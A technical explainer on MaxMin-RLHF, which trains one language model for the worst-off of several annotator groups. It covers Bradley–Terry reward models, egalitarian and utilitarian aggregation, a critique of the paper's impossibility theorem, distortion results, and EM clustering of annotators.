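# MaxMin-RLHF: training a language model for the worst-off group of annotators

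## Background: training on human preferences when annotators disagree

MaxMin-RLHF is a method for training one language model on feedback from people (annotators) who disagree with each other. It sorts the annotators into groups with similar preferences, learns a separate scoring model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group it currently serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *MaxMin-RLHF* as a fix for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. RLHF normally uses one scoring model for everybody.

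In the paper's simplest experiment, a language model writes film reviews. Four fifths of the preference data come from a group that wants positive reviews and hardly cares about length, and the other fifth comes from a group that wants short reviews and hardly cares about tone. Both groups are simulated. A sentiment classifier makes the first group's choices, and the second group always prefers the shorter text. Given a long, glowing review and a short, lukewarm one, the first group chooses the glowing review and the second chooses the lukewarm one, so the glowing review wins four to one when their choices are pooled.

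This conflict is mild because a review that is both short and glowing would satisfy everybody. In other conflicts, no single answer can do this. For example, an answer cannot be both simple enough for a primary school pupil and so technical that only a doctoral student could follow it.

### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF starts from a model trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Such a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a large base model that, given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplies the right name and then continues with scraps of unrelated web pages.

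Developers address this with **supervised fine-tuning**. They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, using the same next-word objective as before. The result is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

**Reward modelling** comes next. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small layer added on top to output the score.

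**Reinforcement learning** then changes the language model itself, now called the policy, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used here, adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO keeps each adjustment small because one large step based on noisy scores can severely degrade the model.

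Later developers followed the training process OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. By Lambert's account, it used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers of current models still train on human preferences, but they have added other stages, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

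### From comparisons to scores

A comparison tells the developer which response won, and the reward model has to turn that into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the probability that an annotator prefers the first at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

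Suppose the glowing review scores 2 and the lukewarm one scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the glowing review in 73 per cent of comparisons. Training picks the reward model's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, which here is 0.31 if the annotator chose the glowing review and 1.31 if the annotator chose the lukewarm one.

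The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1, so the comparisons alone cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

The other concerns how the model explains disagreement. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from older work on how people choose among options. In that work, each option has a fixed value, each act of choosing adds some random noise, and the person picks the option with the higher total. This assumes that everyone shares one scale of value and that a person picks the lower-scoring response only because of noise, which is a reasonable account of a careless annotator but a poor one of somebody who consistently wants shorter reviews.

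### The KL penalty

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores without limit will find responses that score well and read badly. So the reinforcement learning step maximizes reward minus a cost for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's responses to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probability to each response and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

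In theory, this problem has an exact solution. Zeng and colleagues show that each response's probability under the best policy is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the two reviews score 2 and 1 and the reference model writes them equally often, the best policy writes the glowing review 73 per cent of the time with β at 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time with β at 0.2. A modest difference in reward can therefore make the lower-scoring style nearly disappear.

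### Annotator groups and their shares

Chakraborty and colleagues drop the assumption that all annotators share one scale. They divide the annotators into a finite number of groups, each with its own preference distribution. For any prompt and pair of responses, this distribution gives the fraction of the group that prefers the first response. Group $u$ makes up a share η(u) of the annotators, and the shares sum to one. These shares describe only the annotators, who may be quite different from the people who will use the model.

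Pooling all annotators' comparisons averages the groups' preferences, weighted by share. Suppose 90 per cent of the positivity group and 20 per cent of the brevity group prefer the long, glowing review to the short, lukewarm one. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the pooled figure is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A single Bradley–Terry model that matches this figure scores the glowing review about 1.15 points higher than the lukewarm one. Fitted to the brevity group alone, the model would score it about 1.39 points lower. The pooled score difference therefore has the wrong sign for the brevity group, and the paper's impossibility theorem is meant to give a general lower bound on the resulting loss.

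The worst-off group is the one whose expected reward under the current policy is lowest. It is often a minority group, meaning one with few annotators in the data, because a policy trained on pooled data tends to favour the larger group. But the majority can also be the worst-off group. If the reference model already writes two-line reviews in a sour tone, the brevity group starts out satisfied, and the worst-off group is the 80 per cent who wanted something positive. The worst-off group can also change during training, when the policy improves for one group and another is left with the lowest expected reward.

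The paper uses "minority" in two senses. In the experiments it means the smaller group. In the proof of the theorem it means the group whose preferences are farthest from those of the other groups, whatever its size. MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off group, regardless of its size.

### The egalitarian and utilitarian rules

Once each group has its own reward model, somebody has to decide how to weigh one group's reward against another's. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers several rules. The utilitarian rule picks the option with the highest total welfare, or equivalently the highest average. The egalitarian rule picks the option under which the worst-off person does best. Chakraborty and colleagues adopt the egalitarian rule, citing the economist Amartya Sen. Philosophers associate this rule with John Rawls.

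The rules can disagree. Here are two policies with invented rewards:

| Policy | Positivity group (80%) | Brevity group (20%) | Average over annotators | Lowest group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, glowing reviews | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Short, mildly positive reviews | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

A utilitarian chooses the long, glowing reviews because their average reward is 2.4, compared with 1.4 for the short ones. An egalitarian chooses the short reviews because they raise the lowest reward from 0 to 1. The utilitarian will object that four annotators in five lose 1.5 points each so that the fifth can gain 1. The egalitarian can answer that the four were already doing well with the long reviews, while the fifth got no reward from them.

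The groups' shares do not affect the last column, so the egalitarian choice would stay the same even if the brevity group made up only 1 per cent of annotators. This makes the rule attractive to anyone who worries that majorities outweigh everyone else in pooled data. It is also the obvious objection to the rule, since a very small group with odd tastes counts as much as a very large one in choosing the policy.

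The Bradley–Terry model creates a less obvious difficulty. Its fit depends only on differences in reward, so the developer could add 2 to every score in the brevity group's reward model and predict that group's choices equally well. The brevity group's rewards in the table would become 2.0 and 3.0. The lowest group reward would then be 2.0 for the long reviews and 1.5 for the short ones, so the egalitarian would switch to the long reviews. The utilitarian's choice would not change, because the added constant raises both averages equally. The egalitarian rule therefore needs a common zero to determine which group is worse off, and comparisons within each group cannot supply one. Anyone applying the rule to learned rewards has to set that zero some other way, if only by an arbitrary convention.

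Put in place of the single reward, the rule gives the max-min objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. The rule in social choice theory concerns individuals, whereas this objective concerns group averages. An annotator whose tastes fit their group badly may do worse than anyone else and still get no protection from it.

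### Earlier work and the paper's two versions

Max-min had appeared in language model research before. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in Britain to write down their opinions on political questions, and had a 70-billion-parameter model draft statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. A welfare function combined these predictions into a score for each draft, and the system chose the highest-scoring of 16 drafts. The researchers used a family of welfare functions that ranged from the average to the minimum, with one parameter setting the aversion to inequality. They explicitly assumed that welfare is comparable between people.

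Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the agreement of the strongest dissenter. The set-up may explain this better than the rules do, because the model had drafted all the statements with the group's opinions in view, which left the welfare function little to choose between. MaxMin-RLHF applies its rule during training, when the policy can change more. Still, the result shows that two rules with different definitions can select much the same text.

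Other researchers trained several policies and combined them to suit different users. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rewarded soups* that a single model cannot suit everybody. They trained one network per reward from a common starting point, then took weighted averages of the networks' parameters, so that the user's trade-off could be chosen after training. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) did something similar with three pairs of opposed preferences: elementary or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained a policy for each preference and merged the ones a user asked for. Six policies cover all eight combinations of one preference from each pair, and the saving grows as more pairs are added. Chakraborty and colleagues later used preferences from this set in their larger experiments, but kept to a single policy.

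Chakraborty and colleagues released the MaxMin-RLHF preprint in February 2024 with the subtitle "Towards Equitable Alignment of Large Language Models with Diverse Human Preferences". The version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July is subtitled "Alignment with Diverse Human Preferences" and corrects the bound in the impossibility theorem.

### Three kinds of pluralism

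Research on making AI systems serve people with different values is called pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), from the same conference as MaxMin-RLHF, distinguished three things a pluralistic model might do.

- **Overton pluralism.** The model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, or one response that combines them. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance.
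- **Steerable pluralism.** The model takes a value, perspective or group as an extra input and answers faithfully in line with it. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label can flatten the people it describes into a stereotype.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This suits a simulated opinion survey. It also reproduces harmful views in proportion to their popularity, and for a general assistant it is far from clear which population to match.

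For the film reviews, an Overton-pluralistic model would offer both a glowing review and a short one. A steerable model would write whichever the user's group prefers, and a distributional model would write in the first group's style about 80 per cent of the time. The policies that Jang and colleagues merge on request are steerable, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists their work under that heading.

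MaxMin-RLHF fits none of the three neatly. It trains a single policy to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. The policy takes no group label as input, and the objective doesn't reward it for covering the range of reasonable answers or matching how often people give them. The closest match in Sorensen and colleagues' scheme is the jury-pluralistic benchmark, which explicitly models the ratings of different people.

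## Deciding whether one reward model is enough

A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences. To see why, take one prompt and two responses. Let $p_u$ be the fraction of group $u$ that prefers the first response, and let $q$ be the fraction that the reward model predicts. If every annotator judges equally many pairs, the expected training penalty is

$$-\bar{p}\log q-(1-\bar{p})\log(1-q),\qquad \bar{p}=\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u.$$

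Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q=\bar{p}$. The penalty depends on the groups only through their weighted average, so a population that agrees and a sharply divided one with the same average produce the same model.

Suppose 20 per cent of the positivity group and 90 per cent of the brevity group prefer the shorter of two film reviews. If the positivity group's share is 0.8 and the brevity group's is 0.2, the pooled figure is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. That is 0.14 away from the positivity group's figure and 0.56 away from the brevity group's. With two groups, each group's distance from the average is the other group's share multiplied by the size of the disagreement, here 0.7. A group four times as large as the other therefore has a quarter of the other's error.

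### When no set of scores fits the average

So far the reward model has had only one pair to fit. With three or more responses it may be unable to reproduce the averages at all, because an average of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove this and also give an example that makes the trouble easy to see. Two equally large groups assign these rewards to three responses:

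| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

In the pooled comparisons, annotators prefer response 1 to response 3 in 57.5 per cent of cases, and response 2 to response 3 in 52.0 per cent. A single set of scores that matched both figures would have to put response 1 above response 2. But annotators prefer response 2 to response 1 in 50.2 per cent of cases, so no single set of scores fits all three comparisons.

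Shirali and colleagues find that, with unlimited data, the rewards implied by direct preference optimization (DPO) instead rank responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn from the responses in the dataset. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they say that similar reasoning applies to RLHF.

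The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer collected. In the example above, suppose responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data. Raising the share of response 3 from 2 to 4 per cent moves response 1 from second place to first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with respondents grouped by party. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and it changed the top answer for 136 of them.

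Pooled training doesn't reliably serve the utilitarian either. In another of their examples, 90 per cent of annotators slightly prefer a response that the other 10 per cent find offensive. The offensive response has the lower average reward (−0.1 against 0.5) but the higher Borda count (0.53 against 0.47). Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. So even a utilitarian, who cares only about the average, needs some information about who made which choice.

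### A lower bound on the reward mismatch

Chakraborty and colleagues try to quantify the damage that averaging does to each group. They assume a linear reward, $r_\phi(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$. Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed vector of features with length at most $D$, and $\phi$ is the vector of weights that training learns. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights fitted to the pooled data and $\phi_u$ the weights fitted to group $u$ alone. With unlimited data, Lemma 1 in the ICML version gives

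$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D},\qquad \varepsilon=\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\max_{k\neq u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j).$$

TV is the total variation distance, which for one comparison is the difference between two preference probabilities. Groups $u$ and $j$ are the two that are farthest apart, and ε measures how much farther $u$ is from $j$ than any other group is.

The proof begins with the Bradley–Terry formula. Moving the weights by a distance δ changes a predicted probability by at most $4D\delta$, so a large gap in probabilities implies a large gap in weights:

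$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|\ge \mathrm{TV}(p_u,\bar{p})/4D.$$

(The formula actually permits a change of only $D\delta/2$, so the lemma is weaker than it could be, which does no harm.)

It remains to show that group $u$ is far from the pooled average. By the triangle inequality, $\mathrm{TV}(p_u,\bar{p})$ is at least $\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\mathrm{TV}(p_j,\bar{p})$. Because $\bar{p}$ is an average, its distance from group $j$ is at most the weighted average of all the groups' distances from $j$. Group $u$ contributes $\eta(u)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)$ to that weighted average. Subtracting it leaves

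$$\mathrm{TV}(p_u,\bar{p})\ge(1-\eta(u))\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\sum_{k\neq u}\eta(k)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j).$$

Replacing every distance in the last sum by the largest one gives $(1-\eta(u))\,\varepsilon$.

The preprint had a simpler bound, $\frac{1}{2D}\sum_k\eta(k)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_k)$, which would apply to every group that differs from any other, but it is false. For example, if 90, 50 and 10 per cent of three equally large groups prefer the first response, the pooled figure is 50 per cent, so the middle group has no mismatch. Yet the sum in the preprint's bound is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.27, which makes the bound positive. The preprint's proof dropped the absolute values from the definition of total variation distance, and so treated disagreements in opposite directions as if they could not cancel. Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao in connection with the correction.

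The new bound holds in this case. For the middle group, ε is negative, so the lemma places no constraint on it. For the 90 per cent group, measured against the 10 per cent group, ε is 0.4. The proof then shows that the 90 per cent group is at least 0.27 from the average, and the true distance is 0.4.

However, the lemma now covers only outliers, so a small group loses its guarantee as soon as a second group shares its views. Suppose we split the brevity group from the two-review example into two halves with identical preferences, each with 10 per cent of the annotators. Each half is still 0.56 from the pooled figure, but neither is farther from the majority than the other, so ε is zero and the lemma guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the single model reproduces the pooled average exactly, which was impossible in the three-response example.

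### The impossibility theorem

A mismatch in rewards matters only if it leads to a worse policy. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$ minus the KL penalty. Let $\pi_u$ be the policy that maximizes $F_u$, and $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ the policy trained on the pooled reward. The alignment gap is what the group loses by getting the pooled policy. Theorem 1 bounds it from below:

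$$F_u(\pi_u)-F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\;\ge\;C\,\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{\beta^2}.$$

The positive constant $C$ combines the feature bound $D$, the eigenvalue $\lambda_\psi$, and $L_\pi=1/c$, where $c$ is a positive lower bound on every response's probability. The eigenvalue $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi^{\mathsf T}\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is the matrix of all the feature vectors, and it is zero if some features are redundant.

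The argument has five steps.

1. The objective $F_u$ is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. A policy at some distance from $\pi_u$ therefore loses at least half the square of that distance.
2. The lower limit $c$ converts a distance between probabilities into a distance between their logarithms.
3. The exact solution of the KL-penalized problem replaces each log-probability with a reward divided by β. The gap is now bounded by a multiple of $\|r_{\phi^*}-r_{\phi_u}\|^2/\beta^2$.
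4. Because the rewards are linear, this squared distance is at least $\lambda_\psi\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|^2$.
5. Lemma 1 supplies a lower bound on $\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|$.

Three of these steps contain errors. The objections come from working through the printed proof, not from a published critique.

The curvature in step 1 comes entirely from the KL penalty, which has weight β, so the constant should be β. The proof sets it to 1, which overstates the loss by a factor of 20 when β is 0.05.

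More seriously, step 3 leaves out the partition function, the term that makes the probabilities sum to one. If a developer adds 2 to every score, the partition function cancels the change and the best policy stays the same. The true gap between the two policies is then zero, but the printed inequality implies that it is positive because the rewards differ.

Step 5 of the proof needs the square of Lemma 1's bound but uses $\varepsilon(1-\eta(u))$ unsquared. Because this quantity is at most 1, leaving it unsquared can overstate the result. When it is 0.1, for example, the printed bound is ten times larger than the argument supports.

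Even if this argument were repaired, we would learn little from it about the size of the gap. A language model spreads its probability over so many possible responses that $c$ is tiny and the resulting bound is close to zero.

### The exact alignment gap

Fortunately the theorem's main idea doesn't need any of this machinery. The best policy for group $u$ is $\pi_u=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_u/\beta}/Z_u$, where $Z_u$ is the partition function for each prompt. Solving for the reward gives

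$$r_u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_u}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z_u.$$

Put this into $F_u(\pi)$, and the reference model cancels:

$$F_u(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_u(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u)\big].$$

The KL term is zero when $\pi=\pi_u$. Subtracting therefore gives the gap exactly, for any policy π:

$$F_u(\pi_u)-F_u(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_u(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

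The gap is positive whenever the shared policy differs from the group's best policy on prompts that actually occur. This does not require linear rewards or an outlying group, but it does assume that $\pi_u$ is the best of all possible policies, not just the best that a particular network can represent. The theorem's formula for how the gap depends on ε, η and β does not hold in this more general case.

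In the two-review example, with β at 1 and a reference model that writes both reviews equally often, the pooled policy writes the shorter review 34 per cent of the time. The best policy for the positivity group would write it 20 per cent of the time, and the best policy for the brevity group 90 per cent. The formula gives gaps of 0.05 for the positivity group and 0.91 for the brevity group. Lowering β to 0.2 increases the brevity group's gap to 2.09 and reduces the positivity group's to 0.02.

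So single-reward RLHF can fail a minority badly. But each group's gap is measured against a policy made for that group alone, and any shared policy will fall short of that for at least one group if the groups' best policies differ. In the example with β at 1, no shared policy can bring both gaps below 0.35, which is what each group loses if the policy writes the shorter review 58 per cent of the time. A policy trained on the max-min objective can move the loss from one group to another, but it cannot remove it either.

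"Impossibility" is a misleading name for a result about single reward models, because any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the best policy for *some* single reward, which Shirali and colleagues call its induced reward. This includes max-min policies that meet the same condition. The problem with single-reward RLHF is that pooled comparisons can lead to the wrong reward, and we need experiments to find out whether they do in practice.

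### Single reward models in the experiments

The film-review experiment is the smaller of the paper's two language-model experiments and uses GPT-2. Chakraborty and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDb reviews. They started both the reward model and the policy from this fine-tuned model, and trained on the two groups' comparisons, pooled 80 to 20. They then scored the policy's reviews for sentiment and length.

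The policy learned to write very positive reviews and neglected brevity. The evidence is plots of the two scores before and after training, which show the direction of the change but not its exact size.

Averaging alone may not explain the result. When two reviews are equally positive but differ in length, the shorter one wins 60 per cent of the pooled comparisons if the positivity group splits evenly and the brevity group always picks the shorter. A well-fitted single reward model should therefore still give some credit for brevity. A review can be both short and positive, so the policy did not have to sacrifice one for the other. Besides the pooling, the fit of the reward model or the length of the policy's training may have contributed to the neglect of brevity.

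The paper's measurements of reward-model accuracy are more informative. They give the fraction of test comparisons in which a single reward model scores the annotator's chosen response higher, for training sets with different ratios of majority to minority data:

| Majority : minority | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.704 | 0.668 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.488 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
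| 6:1 | 0.452 | 0.724 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.420 | 0.716 | 0.568 |

At 2:1 the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would, and at 10:1 it gets 58 per cent of them wrong. The majority gains much less than the minority loses. The model's accuracy on the majority's choices rises by 0.060 between 1:1 and 2:1, then falls slightly.

The "Total" column is the plain average of the other two, so it weights both groups equally whatever the training ratio. If a developer instead tested on data with the same mix as the training set, the accuracy at 10:1 would be 0.689, almost identical to the 0.686 at 1:1. An ordinary held-out test could therefore miss the problem, and the developer would have to break accuracy down by group to see it.

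Balancing the training data may be a simpler remedy than using several reward models. In the 1:1 row, a single model predicts both groups about equally well. Its accuracy is 0.284 higher for the minority than the 10:1 model's, and 0.048 lower for the majority. A developer who knows each annotator's group could try rebalancing the data first. This would not help where the groups want opposite things from the same prompt, because averaging opposite preferences equally leaves almost no preference either way.

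### The case for keeping one reward model

Some recent theory is kinder to single-reward RLHF. It uses a measure called distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), showed that the distortion of RLHF can be very large when users disagree. In the worst case it grows exponentially with κ, the number by which the Bradley–Terry model multiplies a difference in utility before turning it into a probability. (The papers on distortion write this number as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL weight.)

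In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) study RLHF with clipped rewards and attribute the exponential growth to a different cause, a mismatch between the distribution of responses that annotators compared and the distribution of responses that the reference model writes. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. In a representative case, distortion grows in proportion to $\kappa B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the distributions match, it grows at most in proportion to $\kappa$, which is the best possible rate. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and that diverse preferences do not usually make RLHF break down.

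Developers can therefore take the modest precaution of collecting comparisons on the reference model's own responses instead of reusing a dataset built from other models' outputs. But "best possible" refers to growth rates, and the unavoidable loss can still be considerable. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) restates the optimal worst-case factor for learning from one comparison per user as $\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\kappa+1}{e^\kappa-1}$, which is about 1.08 when κ is 1 and 2.07 when κ is 4.

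More importantly, these results concern the average user. A policy can do well on average while serving a small group badly, so the results answer a utilitarian's worry about single-reward RLHF but not an egalitarian's. Brodkey and colleagues found this pattern in ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated comparisons from the ratings and trained two methods on the pooled comparisons. Neither method fits a single reward model, so the study tests pooling in general rather than RLHF.

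Compared with a baseline that served the four coffees equally often, both methods raised average welfare but lowered welfare for several subgroups. Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion, which compares each subgroup's welfare with its welfare under the best fixed mix of coffees for that subgroup, within the same KL limit. For the worst-served subgroup, distortion averaged 1.28 and 1.25 under the two trained methods and 1.12 under the untrained baseline.

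## Learning a reward model for each group and training for the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group of annotators. Developers rarely know which group each annotator belongs to, so Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups and fit the reward models at the same time, using a version of expectation-maximization (EM).

### Sorting annotators by their choices

Their Algorithm 2 starts with one reward model per group and repeats two steps.

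1. **Assignment.** For each annotator and each reward model, multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's actual choices. Put the annotator in the group whose model has the largest product.
2. **Refitting.** Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators now in its group.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. Group 1's model gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, with a product of 0.224. Group 2's model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, with a product of 0.108. The annotator joins group 1 because its product is higher, even though group 2's model predicted the third choice much better.

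Standard EM would split this annotator between the groups in proportion to each product multiplied by the group's share η. With equal shares, group 1 would get 67 per cent of the annotator's weight. If group 1 had a fifth of the annotators, it would get 34 per cent, and group 2 would be the better guess. Algorithm 2 doesn't use the shares and assigns the annotator entirely to one group. This matters less as the annotator makes more choices. Thirty choices in the same pattern would favour group 1 by about 1,470 to 1, whatever the shares.

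The procedure has four requirements:

- **Annotator identities.** The dataset must record who made each comparison, at least by an anonymous number.
- **Several comparisons from each annotator.** Suppose everyone judges the same pair once, at random. The algorithm can put everyone who chose A in one group and everyone who chose B in the other, and the refitted models will then "confirm" a division that doesn't exist.
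- **A number of groups.** Extra groups can always fit the training data at least as well, so the developer needs held-out comparisons to choose the number.
- **Starting models that differ.** Identical models give every annotator a tie. Different starting points can also lead to different final groups, because the loop can stop at a sorting that no single step improves but that is not the best one.

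Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on 60 simulated training users from two groups. After the fourth iteration, it had assigned every user to the correct group. This was an easy case because they knew the number of groups and had built each one around a single preference. Real annotators may differ by degree, or agree on tone but disagree on length.

### What binary comparisons can reveal

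Sometimes no algorithm can recover the groups from the data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives an example with linear rewards. Half the users have one set of reward weights, and the other half have the same weights with opposite signs. If 80 per cent of one half prefer a response, 20 per cent of the other half do, so users overall split evenly on every comparison. If each user gives only one binary comparison, a population with no preferences would produce the same data, and the developer could not tell the two populations apart even with infinitely many users.

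Asking users to pick the best of three responses can distinguish divided users from indifferent ones. Suppose half the users score three responses 1, 0 and −1, and the other half score them −1, 0 and 1. Every pair still splits evenly, but users choose the middle response from the three only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, if the responses vary enough and don't depend on the user's type, one three-way choice per user is enough to determine the whole distribution of linear preferences.

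The practical gain was smaller in their simulation, which included two exactly opposed personalities and in which each user made a single choice. They used a soft version of EM that trains policies directly, without reward models. It predicted the opposed groups' choices with 51.5 and 55.0 per cent accuracy when trained on binary comparisons, and 58.4 per cent for both groups when trained on three-way choices. Training with the true group labels and plenty of data gave 76.0 and 77.3 per cent.

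Many varied binary comparisons from each user also work. But determining one user's reward weights from that user's choices alone requires a number of comparisons that grows with the number of weights, which is infeasible for a large reward model. Algorithm 2 pools the comparisons within each group, so each annotator has to supply only enough to be assigned to a group.

The formula that Chakraborty and colleagues give for the EM objective obscures this point. It adds up, over single comparisons,

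$$\log\sum_u \eta(u)\,P_u(y_w\succ y_l\mid x),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This depends only on the average across groups, so maximizing it directly would run into the problem of opposed halves. Algorithm 2 avoids the problem by multiplying probabilities over all of an annotator's choices. A developer should therefore implement the algorithm and not the formula.

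Before looking for groups, a developer can check whether the disagreement is stable. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a comparison that splits annotators evenly. The split could arise because everyone is choosing at random, because two halves firmly disagree, or because nobody has a preference but they all have to give an answer. A developer can't tell which explanation is right from anonymous binary data alone.

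Saravanan and colleagues' remedy is to ask some annotators the same question twice. In an even split, two different annotators disagree half the time. If annotators contradict themselves just as often, there is no stable disagreement to cluster, and if they never do, all the disagreement is stable. They prove that the stable part, on a scale from 0 to 1, is twice the difference between the two disagreement rates. For example, if different annotators disagree 50 per cent of the time and annotators contradict themselves 20 per cent of the time, the stable part is 0.6. Letting annotators abstain shows separately how many have no preference.

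The check assumes that the two answers are independent once we know the annotator's type, so people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. Stable disagreement may also come from different readings of the instructions, which a developer would want to correct.

### Taking training steps for the worst-off group

Once the groups have reward models, we can rewrite the max-min objective with a weight for each group:

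$$\max_\pi\min_u \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})
=\max_\pi\min_{\lambda}\sum_u\lambda_u\mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The weights λ are non-negative and sum to one. The weighted average is therefore lowest when all the weight is on the group with the lowest reward, which gives the left-hand side.

The preprint uses this equivalence to connect the method with distributionally robust optimization, which optimizes for the worst case in a set of possible distributions. Here the set contains every mixture of the groups. If the worst-off group gets a reward of 1, any mixture of the groups gets an average of at least 1. This guarantee is useful when the model's users are a different mixture from the annotators, but it doesn't cover users whose preferences match none of the groups.

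Algorithm 1 trains the policy as follows:

1. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy.
2. Find the group with the lowest one.
3. Take a PPO step that raises this group's reward, less the KL penalty.
4. Repeat, choosing the group afresh each time.

As an example without the KL penalty, a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Group 1 gives them rewards of 2 and 0, and group 2 gives them 0 and 1. If the policy picks A with probability $p$, group 1's expected reward is $2p$ and group 2's is $1-p$. The lower of the two is highest when both equal 2/3, at $p=1/3$. If the groups are equally large, the average reward is $(1+p)/2$, so a utilitarian policy always picks A.

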